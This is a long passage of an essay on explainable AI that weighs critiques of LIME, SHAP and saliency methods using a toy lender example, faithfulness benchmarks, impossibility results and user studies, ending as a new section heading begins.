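A much smaller model shows why the choice is hard to settle. Suppose a lender approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has both a job and a guarantor, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). When an applicant has both, how much of the approval is due to the job and how much to the guarantor?

- **Switch one off.** Starting from the actual case, removing either the job or the guarantor changes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature gets a credit of 1.
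- **Switch one on.** Starting from an applicant with neither, adding either of them leaves the output at 0. Each feature gets 0.
- **Average over orders.** In Shapley's method, whichever feature comes second gets the full credit of 1. There are two possible orders, so each feature gets 1/2.

LIME's credits depend on σ, the width of its weighting. If the linear model includes a constant, a very narrow weighting gives each feature a credit close to 1, because the applicant with neither feature has almost no effect on the fit. A very wide weighting gives each feature 1/2. Changing only σ can therefore nearly double both credits.

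There are only four possible applicants, and all these methods agree on what the lender would do with each. Those four decisions are all there is to know about the model, so no other fact about it could show which method assigns credit correctly.

Lundberg and Lee could reply that there is only one approval to share out, so two credits of 1 add up to too much, while two credits of 0 leave the approval unexplained. Their condition of local accuracy excludes both answers and leaves 1/2. This is a good reason to prefer 1/2 if the aim is to divide a total fairly. But an applicant who wonders whether she still needs her guarantor is not trying to divide a total. She needs the first answer, a credit of 1, which means that she would lose the loan without him. Someone with neither a job nor a guarantor, who is considering whether to find one of them, needs the second answer, a credit of 0, which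 means that finding only one would not get the loan.

The credit of 1/2 also fails to distinguish between lenders that behave quite differently. Compare the first lender with one that accepts either a job or a guarantor, and with one whose output is 1/2 for each of them:

| Lender requires | Switch one off | Switch one on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| either | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
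| half a point for each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the applicant loses her guarantor, the first lender refuses the loan and the second lender's decision doesn't change, but SHAP assigns the same credits for both lenders. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example with the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input has a value of 1 and an average of 0. SHAP gives all three inputs the same credit, although a change in X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of the same change in X₁.

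The credits here also depend on the baseline. If the reference person already has a job, the guarantor gets a credit of 1 and the job gets 0.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes credits also states the choices behind them. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) objects to the comparison with scientific models for a related reason. It argues that the methods' assumptions go beyond simplification and differ as much as scientific paradigms do. The guarantor example partly supports this, since a credit of 1/2 is not a simplified version of a credit of 1.

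It also shows that "approximation" describes LIME better than SHAP. The credit of 1/2 is an exact average of the lender's real outputs, and it becomes a bad approximation only if someone uses it to predict. For an applicant with a job and no guarantor, the credits add up to an output of 1/2, but the lender would give her 0. So the 2019 paper's general complaint about approximations doesn't cover everything that is wrong with SHAP, though its more specific points about baselines and weightings do apply.

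### Can a false model still give understanding?

Mittelstadt and colleagues still want engineers to build approximations, which they call a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. If an approximation is accurate, its user can use it to test what would happen if the data were different, or to find the change that would reverse a decision. In that respect it offers more than an explanation of a single decision would. They end by calling for both reliable approximations and contrastive explanations, which give the reason one outcome occurred instead of another. They think contrastive explanations serve affected people better.

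Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring make a stronger case for approximations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). Like Lipton, they observe that human explanations may not reflect how a decision was made, and they add that people rely on these explanations anyway. An approximation can still help a doctor predict how a system will respond to different data, and they cite a study in which radiologists judged chest X-rays more accurately with the help of one. But a doctor can also examine the X-ray herself, and she sees enough cases to learn when the system fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues already thought approximations useful for this type of user.

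The philosopher Will Fleisher challenges the critics more directly. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, is mainly answering people who dismiss these methods as mere rationalisation. He reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
2. It does not always reproduce the black box's outputs.
3. A model with both of these defects probably gives no significant understanding.

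Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful science has many counterexamples to it. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but students who learn the law still understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite, asexually reproducing population. Such false assumptions, called *idealisations*, keep a model simple, show which details make no important difference, and let people concentrate on the pattern they care about.

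He thinks LIME does the same. Its linear model is simple enough to work through by hand. The greyed-out patches of a photograph show which parts did not matter, and the focus on nearby inputs picks out changes people might actually make. In a footnote, he says Mittelstadt and colleagues noticed the same similarity to scientific models but drew the opposite conclusion.

Fleisher is right that a false model can give understanding, and anyone who rejects LIME simply because it is an approximation has to explain why the gas law is different. But Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that an approximation can explain if its recipients understand its limits. The gas law meets that condition, and Fleisher himself mentions that its limits are well understood. Physicists leave out the interactions between molecules because they have established that these hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature.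 When LIME leaves out a word, the reason may only be that the user asked for six words and this one ranked seventh.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) develops this reply to Fleisher. She argues that the gas law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to see where it is false, whereas most people who receive an explanation of a neural network cannot tell where that explanation is false. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The institute later removed this idealisation because it overstated farms' responsibility for the pollution.

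One of her tests for a good idealisation is to remove the features that an explanation presents as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. SHAP's account of B's refusal fails this test. It gives B's seven years in the job a credit of −0.01, but the refusal becomes an approval if they are replaced with A's two. The idealisation has removed the only feature that, if changed on its own, would have reversed the decision without altering B's finances.

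Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter most, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He suggests judging LIME and SHAP models as scientists judge their own models, by predictive success and other theoretical virtues. These criteria would help with a badly fitted LIME model, but they cannot be used to choose between credits of 1, 0 and 1/2 for the guarantor, because each follows correctly from the lender's behaviour. The remedy there is to state the question each number is used to answer. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a faithful account of a reliable model does not by itself justify a claim about the world.

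The weakest part of the 2019 critique is therefore its suggestion that approximations are not explanations, because that depends on how one defines "explanation". Its claim about the audience is much harder to dismiss, because the same number can be harmless to one reader and mislead another. An engineer who sees a credit of −0.01 for B's years in the job can check it by running the toy lender with other values. B has only the −0.01, and would reasonably take it to mean that her time in the job was not the problem.

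## Have later tests borne out the criticism of approximate explanations?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argued from small examples and philosophy of science, and did not measure how well the popular explanation methods work. Others have since run experiments on these methods and proved theorems about them. Most of this work concerns *faithfulness*, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. The results largely support the critique, but some also count against the contrastive explanations that Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred.

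### Scrambling the model

One important test came out in October 2018, a month before the critique first appeared online. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. If such a map reflects what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, with those from a properly trained network.

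Plain gradients passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. An engineer who used such a map to debug a network would mostly be looking at the outlines in the photograph.

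The results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, were mixed. After several blocks of layers were scrambled, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, almost immediately lost all correlation with those in the original map. People who judge these maps by eye can therefore easily miss that the model no longer works.

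These tests can show that a method ignores the model, but a method that passes may still describe the model wrongly. Adebayo and colleagues mostly tested gradient-based methods, so their results are little evidence about LIME or SHAP. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the data. It used pictures that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

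### The disagreement problem

If two methods explain the same decision differently, an engineer has to decide which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They minded when the methods differed on which features came top, in what order, or whether a feature counted for or against the outcome, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

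Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both, and the other two measures compare the order of features that the user selects. They then compared six methods on four datasets:

- **News articles:** most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.
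- **Photographs divided into patches:** LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90.
- **Photographs pixel by pixel:** the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001.
- **Criminal defendants and loan applicants:** methods disagreed as much or more about a neural network as about a simple logistic regression.

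Feature agreement was somewhat higher than the stricter measures on the defendant dataset, but this means little. The dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky, because an explanation is most useful when the model is doing something nobody expected. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or expressed no idea how to do it, though this figure comes from only the 14 people who said they met the problem in their own work.

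Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. In the example of the lender who requires both a job and a guarantor, credits of 1, 0 and 1/2 were all correct answers to different questions. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* even argues that comparing methods may be meaningless if they rest on different assumptions about what an explanation is. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would reduce confusion for engineers, but it wouldn't guarantee accuracy, because two methods can agree on the wrong features.

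### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of this disagreement. They prove that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a linear model g to the black box f around the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ

The methods differ in which changes they make to the input (the *neighbourhood*) and in how they measure the error (the *loss*, ℓ).

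| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switch features off, with more weight on copies close to the original | outputs |
| SHAP (kernel version) | switch features off, with Shapley's weights | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | add random noise to every feature | slopes |
| Plain gradients | the same, with the noise shrinking to zero | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | multiply the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |

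This result expresses the 2019 claim mathematically, and it covers SHAP too. The guarantor's credit of 1/2 is an exact average of real outputs, but it is also the slope of the best-fitting linear model that must be right about applicants with both features and applicants with neither. The result does not cover DeepLIFT, which Mittelstadt and colleagues discussed alongside LIME and SHAP.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. So looking for the best explanation makes no sense until someone has specified the neighbourhood. The theorem does not show where the explanation fits badly, though, and that neighbourhood may consist of cases that nobody cares about.

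Experiments by Han and colleagues show that the design of a test can determine which explanation method does best. They used data on national life expectancy and on applicants for home-equity credit, and explained 100 predictions for each model. They then changed the features that each method had ranked as unimportant and checked how little the model's output changed. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when they set those features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

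### What attributions cannot reveal

A rejected applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have improved her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing on such questions. The theorem applies to any method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is *linear* if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

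Suppose three lenders score applicants on income alone. An applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is someone who earns £60,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its credit to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score.

| Lender | Score at £25,000 | At £30,000 | At £35,000 | At £60,000 | Credit for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
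| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

The first two lenders produce the same credit, but a £5,000 raise would help the applicant with the first and hurt her with the second. The third lender treats her exactly as the first does at any income from £25,000 to £35,000, yet her credit has the opposite sign. The credit depends on what the model does at £60,000, which is irrelevant to her question.

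The general theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, no rule that uses the credit alone to tell apart two local behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls, is guaranteed to beat a coin flip. The rate of correct detections that such a rule can guarantee is never higher than the rate of false alarms it risks.

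This is a worst-case result, so it might not apply to the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well explanation methods predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

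SHAP was designed to divide up a total, but people use it to predict the effect of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend defining the exact question first and then running the model many times to answer it. In their example, with ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases in which the features matter, with no false alarms. A rejected applicant could not run a bank's model that many times, though the bank easily could.

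### What a recipient can infer

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider a recipient who knows only what kind of model made the decision. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the prediction alone left open. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can decide any finite set of other cases in any way and still produce the same SHAP values for the case being explained. SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows the depth is limited. Similarly, gradients are informative only if the recipient knows there is a limit to how fast they can change.

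This comes close to proving the 2019 claim that an approximation helps only people who know its limits. Günther and colleagues suggest telling people those limits, for instance by stating how stable the model is around the case in question. But "informative" is a weak standard, since an explanation meets it by ruling out a single pattern. For trees of depth 20, their proof relies on a sample of about a million cases.

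The same paper also poses a problem for Mittelstadt and colleagues, because its criticism applies to counterfactual explanations too. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with £5,000 more income, she learns nothing about how a complex model treats other people, unless the lender also guarantees that no smaller change would have been enough. She does learn what would have happened with one alternative application, which may be all she wanted. The definition leaves this out because a single point has no chance of appearing in a random sample.

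Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be unstable if retraining changes the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (without ties) when features are strongly correlated. If applicants' incomes and savings rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate one that relies on savings. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, and a ranking that stays the same must either declare a tie or be wrong about one of the models. This problem comes from the data and the training, so a better approximation of the model cannot remove it.

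### Which test of faithfulness?

Benchmarks conflict over which methods are faithful. Sarpong and Commey point out that one common benchmark checks whether the credits add up to the change in output, a test that SHAP passes by construction. Two others remove features. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls without the features that an explanation names, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when only those features remain. A faithful explanation should score high on the first and low on the second.

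Suppose a lender gives a score of 1 to anyone with both a job and a guarantor, 0.4 to anyone else with savings, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has all three. One explanation of her score names her job and another names her savings.

| Explanation | Fall when removed (higher is better) | Fall when kept alone (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "Her job" | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "Her savings" | 0 | 0.6 |

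The first test ranks the job higher, while the second ranks the savings higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three standard measures can conflict in this way, and argues that the conflict is not a measurement error. Judging whether an explanation is accurate requires knowing what it claims, and a bare list of features could mean either that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The right reading depends on what the explanation is for.

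Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give rejected applicants. It compares an applicant with an approved reference customer, computes Shapley credits on a logarithmic scale, and reports the largest. For Applicant B and the toy lender, with A after two years as the reference, the credits towards approval would be −1.45 for debt, −1.34 for income and +0.33 for years in the job. (On the ordinary scale, her years in the job got −0.01, so even the sign depends on the scale.)

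A letter with two reasons would therefore name her debt and her income. It passes the test of whether changing a named feature would reverse the decision, since she would have got the loan with either A's debt or A's income. It fails Sullivan's test, that everything left out must be irrelevant, because it omits her years in the job, which were relevant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

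Tests that remove features must replace them with something, just as attribution methods must. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects how these methods rank on two widely used image tests.

Some recent results favour the methods. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares explanations of a medical image classifier on ten measures of faithfulness. SHAP had an average rank of 4.2, close to the 3.4 of the paper's own method, even though that method is trained to do well on such measures. LIME was far behind at 12.3, although it had sometimes beaten SHAP in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Plain gradients had a worse average rank (13.2), but a much smaller error than SHAP or the paper's method on the measure of how well an explanation predicts the output's response to changes.

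*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the credit SHAP assigned to 116 features inside a language model with the measured effect of altering each one. SHAP's scores had a modest correlation with the size of the effect, about 0.26 to 0.28, which is unlikely to be chance, but no significant correlation with its direction. The weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

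Engineers can also change the model to suit the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance. It also requires the model to have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way, so that masking a word, for example, doesn't produce an input unlike any it has seen. These requirements make a claim of faithfulness precise enough to check, but they don't help with a model already trained without such inputs.

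### What is left of the 2019 critique?

The best-supported claim is that an approximation holds only within some range, and that its recipient needs to know the range. Han and colleagues prove the first part for linear explanations of non-linear models, and Günther and colleagues come close to proving the second. The complaint about arbitrary baselines and weightings has also held up well, and it now applies to the tests as much as to the methods.

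Other parts of the criticism look weaker. Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote that the field generally avoided testing its approximations, which is no longer true. Approximation is also not always the main problem. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, LIME's rough local fit was sometimes more useful for answering local questions than SHAP, whose credits add up exactly. Contrastive explanations are also subject to the limits on what one explanation can reveal about a complex model.

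*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) takes a position close to that of the 2019 paper. It considers explanations vital, but warns that an explanation that is unfaithful, unstable or irrelevant to the person who gets it can do more harm than none. In one example, a bank runs SHAP twice with different random seeds and gets two different sets of important features. The paper also warns that companies can manipulate explanations to serve their own interests. Its examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate these harms but don't show how common the harms are.

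None of these experiments tested the claims about people like Applicant B. The only human subjects were researchers, engineers and data scientists, and nobody measured whether lay recipients misread an approximation or whether a contrastive explanation would have served them better.

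## What does a good explanation do for the person who receives it?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person who receives it. In the constructive half of *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore look at how people explain things to one another. They rely on Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. According to Miller, everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

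### What people want when they ask why

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that such an explanation must cite a difference between the two cases, namely a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case that didn't happen.

The toy lender refused Applicant B after seven years in her job. The arithmetic behind the refusal is the same whatever she compares herself with, but the explanation she needs depends on the comparison. She may be comparing herself with her own position five years earlier, when the lender would have approved her. Her income and debt have not changed since then, so the explanation is her years in the job. Or she may be comparing herself with Applicant A, who has also been in his job for seven years and got the loan. In that case, the explanation is the difference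 in their income and debt.

Miller found that people prefer contrastive explanations, and not only because they are shorter. People also tend to ask for them when something seems abnormal or inappropriate. B might not wonder why a lender worries about debt, but she would probably wonder why it now refuses her with finances it would have accepted when she was new in her job.

Explanations are selective because any event has far more causes than anyone wants to hear about. The causes of B's refusal include the lender's training data and its decision to set the threshold at 0.5. Even if she asks only about her own application, each of these changes would have got her the loan:

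- £3,000 less debt
- £3,000 more income
- two more years in the job
- three fewer years in the job

Which facts to mention depends on what B wants to know and what she already believes. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start their definition from counterfactual explanations but argue that a good explanation must also take account of how far the listener already believes each fact. B knows that lenders dislike debt, so hearing about the £3,000 would surprise her less than hearing about her years in the job.

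Explanations are social because the explainer has to find out what the other person believes and wants to know, which often takes more than one exchange. If the lender tells B that she owes too much, she will hear about her years in the job only if she asks why the same debt would have been acceptable five years ago. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational system built for such exchanges. It records what each explanation method is meant to communicate. When the explanation on the screen cannot answer a user's question, the system points out the mismatch and offers one that can.

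Mittelstadt and colleagues favour contrastive methods partly because a computer can find an alternative application exactly, without approximating the model. They concede that a single alternative may not be the one the applicant cares about. If the lender tells B only about the £3,000 of debt, she can't judge whether it should have counted her years in the job against her.

### From explanation to argument

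B might accept everything the lender tells her about those years and still object that no lender should penalise steady employment. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to help her make that argument. They draw on the philosopher Douglas Walton, who treats explaining as a dialogue in which the explainer must support claims, not just state them. They see a resemblance to Jürgen Habermas's view that a norm is justified only if everyone affected could accept it in free discussion. On this view, an explanation gives people the facts they need to discuss whether a decision was justified.

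"Justified" can mean two things here. Biran and McKeown, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, define a justification as a reason to believe that a prediction is correct. In this sense, B could demand evidence that people like her default more often. But she could also argue that the practice would be unfair even if they did. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that people can legitimately disagree about both kinds of standard, and that society may have to settle such disagreements democratically.

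Mittelstadt and his co-authors argue that an explanation should make a decision contestable, so that people can debate and challenge its justification. Companies would then have to keep the records needed to investigate a decision later. A company that explains a decision with an approximation would also have to tell the people affected where the approximation holds and why the company chose that range.

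The argument shows that an explanation would help B challenge the lender, but not that it would be enough. Walton's dialogue also requires the lender to respond. A lender that sends a clear letter and closes the file has explained its decision without exposing it to challenge. An explanation isn't always necessary either, since most of the patients who appealed against UnitedHealth's refusals reportedly won without knowing how nH Predict worked.

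### True, complete and useful

Mittelstadt's Handbook chapter distinguishes between two ways in which an explanation can be good. *Causal validity* is a matter of whether it is true and complete. *Meaningfulness* is a matter of how well it conveys relevant information to a particular audience. If the lender sent B its three formulas, the explanation would have high causal validity but mean nothing to her. The chapter also collects criteria from the literature, some for the content of an explanation and others for the way people communicate it. The main ones would apply to B as follows:

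| Criterion | What it requires in B's case |
|---|---|
| **Content** | |
| Truthfulness | The factors named really did affect her score. |
| Novelty | She learns more than that her score was too low. |
| Sparsity | She gets one or two reasons instead of eleven parameters. |
| Fidelity | Any simplified model gives the same decisions as the real one, mistakes included. |
| Stability | A colleague with the same finances and six years in the job gets similar reasons. |
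| Consistency | Another model trained on the same data for the same task would yield similar reasons. |
| **Communication** | |
| Interactivity | She can ask follow-up questions. |
| Local relevance | The answer addresses the comparison she has in mind. |
| Local comprehensibility | She can follow it without knowing what a sigmoid is. |

These criteria can conflict. The example of income and savings showed that truthful explanations of two equally accurate models can be inconsistent. Mittelstadt does not rank the criteria, so anyone who applies them has to decide which matter most for their purpose.

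The distinction between validity and meaningfulness goes back to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel's ideal explanation derives an event from general laws and a full statement of the circumstances. Wesley Salmon thought explanatory knowledge was mainly knowledge of the mechanisms that produce an event, and he also used the idea of a complete explanatory text as a benchmark. For both, what counts as a full explanation does not depend on the audience, which matters only when someone has to decide which part of the explanation to pass on.

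Pragmatists reject this separation. Bas van Fraassen argued that explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, so that nobody can say what a good explanation is without knowing who asked and why. Peter Achinstein accepted that an explanation can be correct regardless of its audience, but denied that any explanation is best for everyone. In software engineering, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses even more terms than van Fraassen, defining an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something in a given context and for a given goal.

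The toy lender comes unusually close to Hempel's ideal. Its three formulas and B's three inputs entail her score of 0.46, leaving unexplained only how the parameters got their values. The example also lends some support to David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. Anyone who has the formulas can work out the answer to both of B's comparisons, so the full explanation already contains the contrastive ones. But B can't work them out herself, so she needs someone to pick the right comparison for her, whichever theory of explanation is correct.

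Mittelstadt declines to take sides, since both camps accept that a true explanation can fail its audience. That seems reasonable, as long as explanations must still be true. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the danger of explanations that are faithful to the model but that no one can use, and of friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did.

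### Tests on people

The Handbook chapter calls for empirical research into which explanations work in practice, and an important set of experiments already existed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in total to estimate apartment prices, mostly with the help of a linear model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used two features for some people and eight for others, and only some people could see its coefficients.

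People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, which made it the most interpretable version by the practical test that Mittelstadt mentions. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although the model was more accurate than they were.

The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that coefficient corrected the mistake *less* than people who couldn't. A repeat with prices scaled down to the American average gave the same result.

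Too much information seems to have caused the problem. In a later experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output and made larger errors of their own.

The coefficients were the model itself, so no explanation could have been more faithful. The experiments therefore support Mittelstadt's view that causal validity is not enough. They also fit Miller's account of selection, because people did worst with the longest list and drawing their attention to something abnormal helped. But the experiments didn't test contrastive explanations, so they don't show that one would have worked better.

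*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Whether the AI's advice came with an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into studying explanations.

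People who are worse than the AI at a task may also be worse at judging when to trust it. In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone scored 55%, and together they reached 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Explanations are supposed to help people judge when to trust the AI, but on average they made disappointingly little difference.

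The average may hide a difference between studies that gave participants feedback and those that didn't. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better, by 0.30. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies had varied the feedback experimentally. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

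If this result holds up, explanations mainly help people who can learn over many cases when the AI is right. This would fit the 2019 claim that approximations suit experts who know the approximations' limits. A radiologist may learn how the biopsies turned out, but B gets one refusal and never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan.

Even experts may make little use of explanations at work. In a 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them.

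All this is indirect evidence about contestability, because the experiments measured how well people make decisions with an AI's help, while Mittelstadt and colleagues are mainly concerned with the people whom decisions affect. A direct test would give refused applicants different kinds of explanation, include some refusals known to be mistaken, and record who challenges which decisions and whether they succeed.

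### When the explainer does not want an argument

Such a test would also need an explainer who does not want to be challenged. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer may want to create trust while the recipient wants to understand, and may therefore choose an explanation that discourages questions. A company could attribute a decision to an acceptable-sounding feature, such as a postcode or "leadership", that stands in for a legally protected one. In the Handbook chapter's example, a law school could truthfully explain the same admissions decision by an applicant's ethnicity, exam results or earlier grades. Mittelstadt adds that the need to explain can distort decisions, because it favours actions that are easy to explain even when others would be better for the user.

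Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make this conflict of interest their main argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Engineers who debug a model together all want the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation against it. The bank also has little reason to protect a reputation for honesty with someone it deals with only once.

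The bank can exploit every choice that affects an explanation, from the method and its settings to the model itself. Bordt and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset of German loan applicants, with 20 features per person. A common type of black-box model yielded more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals worked on another model that had made the same decision.

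Even with only three features to choose from, B's lender can pick an explanation that discourages further questions. It could write to her, "If you had owed £3,000 less, we would have approved your loan." This is true, short and easy to understand, and it tells her what to do next. It meets nearly all the criteria in the Handbook chapter. But it also sounds so reasonable that she is unlikely to ask about anything else, so she would never learn that the same debt would have been acceptable when she was new in her job. An explanation can therefore be valid and meaningful, in Mittelstadt's sense, and still help the lender avoid a challenge.

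Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations. To check whether the explanations match the model, the examiner would need to run the model, and anyone who can run it can test it directly for discrimination. This argument is convincing for a regulator but doesn't help B, who can't run the model.

They also go too far in calling explanations of this kind "to a certain degree, incontestable". B could test the letter by paying off £3,000 and applying again. If the lender hadn't changed its model or threshold, a second refusal would prove the letter wrong, though she can't check what it left out.

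Miller's point that explanation is social matters more here than Mittelstadt and colleagues make explicit. If B could ask the lender her own questions, and the lender had to run the model to answer them, it would no longer control which comparison she sees. She could ask what would have happened after two years in the job instead of seven, and she would learn that the loan would have been approved. She would still have to think of asking, and an adviser who had collected the answers given to many refused applicants would be more likely to spot the pattern.

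## Can a decision be explained without opening the black box?

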